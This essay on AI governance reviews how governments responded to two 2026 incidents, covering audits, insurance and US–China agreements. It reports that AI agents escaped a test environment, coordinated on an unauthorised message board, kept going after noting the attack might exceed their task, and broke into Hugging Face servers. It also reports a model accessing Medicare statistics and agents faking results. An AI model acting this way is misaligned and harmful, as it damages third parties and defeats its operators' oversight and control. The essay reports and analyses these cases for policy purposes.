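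Most of these industries learned from failures too small to be disasters, and this is the hardest part of their approach to copy for the worst AI failures. An aviation regulator can tell that a precaution is working when incidents become less frequent. If a catastrophic AI failure would come from a capability that weaker systems lack, officials could reduce small failures for years without learning whether the risk of catastrophe had changed. SUBSAFE depends less on such feedback because it requires evidence about each part before a dive.

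Successes are also easier to find than failures. The Navy celebrates SUBSAFE every year, but few institutions keep records of safety programmes that legislators quietly closed. In 2006, California prepared for a possible bird flu pandemic by spending more than $200 million on three mobile hospitals, 2,400 portable ventilators and a stockpile of about 50 million masks. A list of successful reforms compiled in 2010 would probably have included this programme. But in 2011, facing a budget deficit, the state stopped paying the $5.8 million a year that it cost to maintain the hospitals and supplies. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the mobile hospitals were gone.

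## Have the AI incidents of 2026 changed what governments do?

Most of the reforms in other fields followed a disaster. The AI incidents of 2026 did far less harm, so they test whether near misses are enough to make governments act. They led to inquiries, bills and promises, but by the start of December neither Australia's parliament nor the US Congress had passed a law in response.

### The two breaches

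In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they took over servers and obtained passwords and some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world.

The other breach was smaller but affected a government directly. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI says the model took no personal health records.

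In both breaches, an AI system acted against its operators' intentions, though neither was an AI failure, because neither did catastrophic harm. The Australian government found out about the Medicare breach because OpenAI reported it, and the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that nobody might have discovered it otherwise.

### Loss of control or poor security?

Some people see the July attack as early evidence of loss of control. The agents worked together through an unauthorised message board, and some carried on after noting that the attack might be outside their task. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI isn't the only company with such problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause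 investigations* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. That count doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it doesn't include the times agents behaved properly.

Others see poor security and badly designed tests. OpenAI ran the models with reduced safeguards and gave them some tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in its monitoring and governance. The agent was looking for answers to a test and "wasn't trying to break things", according to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging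 Face's report (Fortune, 2026).

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The two explanations are compatible because an escape requires both a system that tries to get out and a barrier that fails to stop it.

Suppose an official thinks a system has a 4% chance of attempting something catastrophic, and that the barriers would then have a 10% chance of failing. The risk of AI failure is 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%, so testing that halves it is worth 1 unit in the earlier example. If the July attack persuades her that the barriers would fail 40% of the time, the risk rises to 1.6% and the testing is worth 4 units, more than the 3 it costs. An official who blames the attack only on poor security should therefore still worry more about AI failure, at least until someone shows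 that the barriers have improved.

The two readings suggest spending money on different things. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. This is reassuring about released products, but OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the attack. A government that regulated only released products would have had no authority over that model.

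### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered a review in September, and on 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in Sydney. He apologised and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

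The committee's leaders, one from each main party, then urged Albanese to introduce independent safety audits. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* says they wanted auditors to have access to companies' systems and to report dangers to the government. They also proposed requiring anyone training a frontier model in Australia to give the country's signals intelligence agency early access to it.

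On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator, compulsory reporting of security breaches and independent checks of the most advanced models, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties".

The published recommendations are weaker than the announcement. The government accepted all 18, but the one on reporting is only to "consider" a mandatory system, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so a minister could follow it and still decide against compulsory reporting. The review also proposed options for a new offence of failing to prevent an incident. The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether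 the proposals match what went wrong.

Some of this was already planned. Earlier in the year, Albanese had announced an office to coordinate AI regulation. Before the committee wrote to him, his government was also planning a law on standards for advanced models, which it hoped to introduce by the end of 2026 and pass in early 2027. The Medicare breach clearly caused the review, and probably strengthened the case for compulsory reporting and penalties.

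### Washington's response

The US government had begun to intervene before the July attack. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to some of its models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration lifted those controls about a month later, showing that it could both impose and remove restrictions on a powerful model quickly (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

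The most important safety bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also had earlier origins. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) traces it to a draft they had published on 4 June. The bill would make developers report incidents, plan for severe risks and submit to independent checks.

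The attack had a clearer influence on the Stop Rogue AI Act, whose sponsors cited it when they announced the bill in September. The bill would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

Senators from both parties were negotiating another bill that month. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that their main motive was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic rather than the attack. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In the House, the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI development because the country would "lose our edge to China". WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026)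 reports that he told worried companies to slow down by themselves if they wanted to.

Investigators moved faster than legislators. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August demanding more details about the attack, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. These inquiries can force a company to hand over information, but not to change how it tests its models. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

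On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, and an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord came less than three weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development, so the breaches were not the only likely cause.

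Illinois has gone further than the accord by putting audits of AI developers into law. A state law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, but Congress can override it. The original FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York with federal rules.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. Many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than escaped AI agents, and the poll does not separate the two.

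*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, widen the duty to report incidents, and require audits when a company uses AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus on AI safety. The caucus plans to assess the causes of serious incidents and advise Congress on how to respond, but it can't compel anyone to cooperate.

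When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two-thirds, so they will need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

Even if the FRONTIER Act passes, it may not restrain a president determined to win a race. It would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", including one the developer used only internally. But presidents choose their commerce secretaries and can dismiss them, so a president who opposed any delay could make sure the secretary didn't use the power.

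### The United States and China

In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House announcement. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the governments did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each would tell the other.

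Trump's remarks after the summit suggest that the channel won't carry much information. He said the United States was not "going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead should not open its technology to its rival (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A government that fears revealing its progress may hesitate to report an incident, because describing what a system did wrong also reveals what it can do.

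The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi's government described the aim more broadly, as keeping AI under human control. At the same summit, Trump promised to oppose any global effort to regulate or limit AI (Amar Ujala, *APEC समिट*).

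The evidence that the breaches led to these agreements is weak. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risk in Geneva in 2024, and later that year Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding extends that idea to other military decisions. The incident channel is more closely connected to the events of 2026, but neither government has said that those events prompted it.

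| Response | Does it bind anyone? | Who would check compliance? | When does it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian safeguards | Only once parliament passes a law | A new regulator | Early 2027 at the soonest |
| White House accord | No | Outside auditors and a White House appointee | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if it becomes law | Licensed independent organisations and the commerce department | No date |
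| US–China incident channel | No penalty for ignoring it | Nobody named | No date |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | No published treaty | Nobody named | Announced 19 November 2026 |

Tan predicted that a limited disaster would do little to slow a race, and Washington's behaviour so far fits that prediction. Australia has gone further, perhaps because it has no leading AI developer and so has little to lose from regulating the industry, or because its government was itself a victim.

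### Investigations and audits

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. This would help correct a developer's optimism about its own systems and make known dangers harder to hide.

An investigation can still miss important evidence if the developer sets its limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the start of the agents' message board in May and the Medicare breach in June. A government racing to develop AI could avoid such an investigation by not requesting one, or could classify an incident in a military programme. Both would be harder if investigators had a legal right of access,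 as air accident investigators do.

Audits can find problems before an incident, so they also help against inattention. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess developers. Licensing should keep out auditors that lack independence, but developers might still choose the least demanding licensed auditors. Only Congress could repeal the audit requirement, though a president in a hurry could appoint an under secretary who expected little of the auditors.

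### Assurance in defence contracts

The national security memorandum Trump signed in June makes safety a requirement for the AI the government buys. In his section of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, explains that systems must be reliable, withstand unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable if they start to go wrong. Agencies are to build their own testing facilities instead of relying on a civilian standards body.

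Contract terms give suppliers a commercial reason to care about alignment, and government tests can expose suppliers' exaggerations. These measures do much less to correct the sponsoring agency's optimism, because the agency that wants the system also judges whether it is safe. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for the result, and they are all in one chain of command. The president could relax these requirements with another memorandum, so Nguyen wants Congress to put them into law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of the emphasis on accountability but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out.

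One term could make a failure harder to stop, because it bars companies from disabling or substantially changing a system in use without the government's approval. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. A company could obey both by keeping the switch and asking before using it. But if its engineers noticed a danger before the government did, they would have to wait for permission from an agency that might badly want the system to keep running.

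### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is mainly a remedy for poor incentives. Suppose a developer owns assets worth 50 units and a failure would cost the world 500. Bankruptcy limits the developer's loss to a tenth of the harm, so like the leader who bears that share, it will not pay 3 units for testing that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. Now suppose the law makes it insure 400 units of damage, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. Testing then cuts the premium from

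0.02 × 400 = 8 units to 0.01 × 400 = 4 units

and the developer buys the testing because it saves more than it costs. A premium also turns a disaster nobody has seen into a bill that managers see every year, which may help people who ignore rare events.

This works only if the insurer measures the risk well and rewards real precautions. Trout notes that insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, or accept paperwork as proof of safety. People with insurance may also take less care, because someone else will pay. He therefore prefers a requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the largest developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns.

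No insurer could pay for the worst catastrophes, and the insurance requirement wouldn't apply to a programme that a government ran itself. A government in an AI race could also protect its companies by capping their liability, as the United States did for nuclear power in 1957.

### Asking underwriters to price a catastrophe

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. Under a US terrorism insurance programme, they had to work out what they would owe if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Officials set the details of the scenario, including the wind.

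*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for AI. One team would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes. Underwriters working independently would estimate how likely each was and what it would cost, and officials would combine the results. Repeating the exercise would gradually add dangers nobody had thought of before, which safety estimates built from a list of known faults miss. It would also counter the habit of expecting the future to be no worse than the past.

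Carpenter and colleagues think the method would also restrain exaggerated fears, because it requires turning a vague worry into a chain of events that an underwriter can judge implausible. But a vivid story can seem more likely than it is, particularly to the people who wrote it, which is a good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters separate. Underwriters also have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability.

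Even a government racing to develop AI would have no strategic reason to refuse such an exercise, since it would not delay any system. But the government could still ignore the results.

### Do concrete warnings persuade better?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which in each set were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and ranked worst or second-worst for most groups.

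This evidence shows which messages people prefer, not what they or their governments would do. The method forces people to rank messages, so even the one ranked last may still persuade. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one as a reason for political action. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want to mobilise the public, and they did not test officials. If voters demand protection for jobs, a government may respond with a retraining scheme that does nothing to prevent AI failure.

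Events in 2026 give mixed evidence on whether governments respond more to actual incidents or to warnings of catastrophe. The Medicare breach was technically simpler than the attack on Hugging Face, but it involved an institution that Australians value, and it dominated Australian news before Albanese announced his regulator. Yet the US Senate talks reportedly owed more to Coxon, who had warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Many British lawmakers also signed ControlAI's statement about extinction after meeting its staff. Politicians may respond to catastrophic warnings more readily than the public does, or they may pay more attention when someone warns them in person or has just given up a job over the issue.
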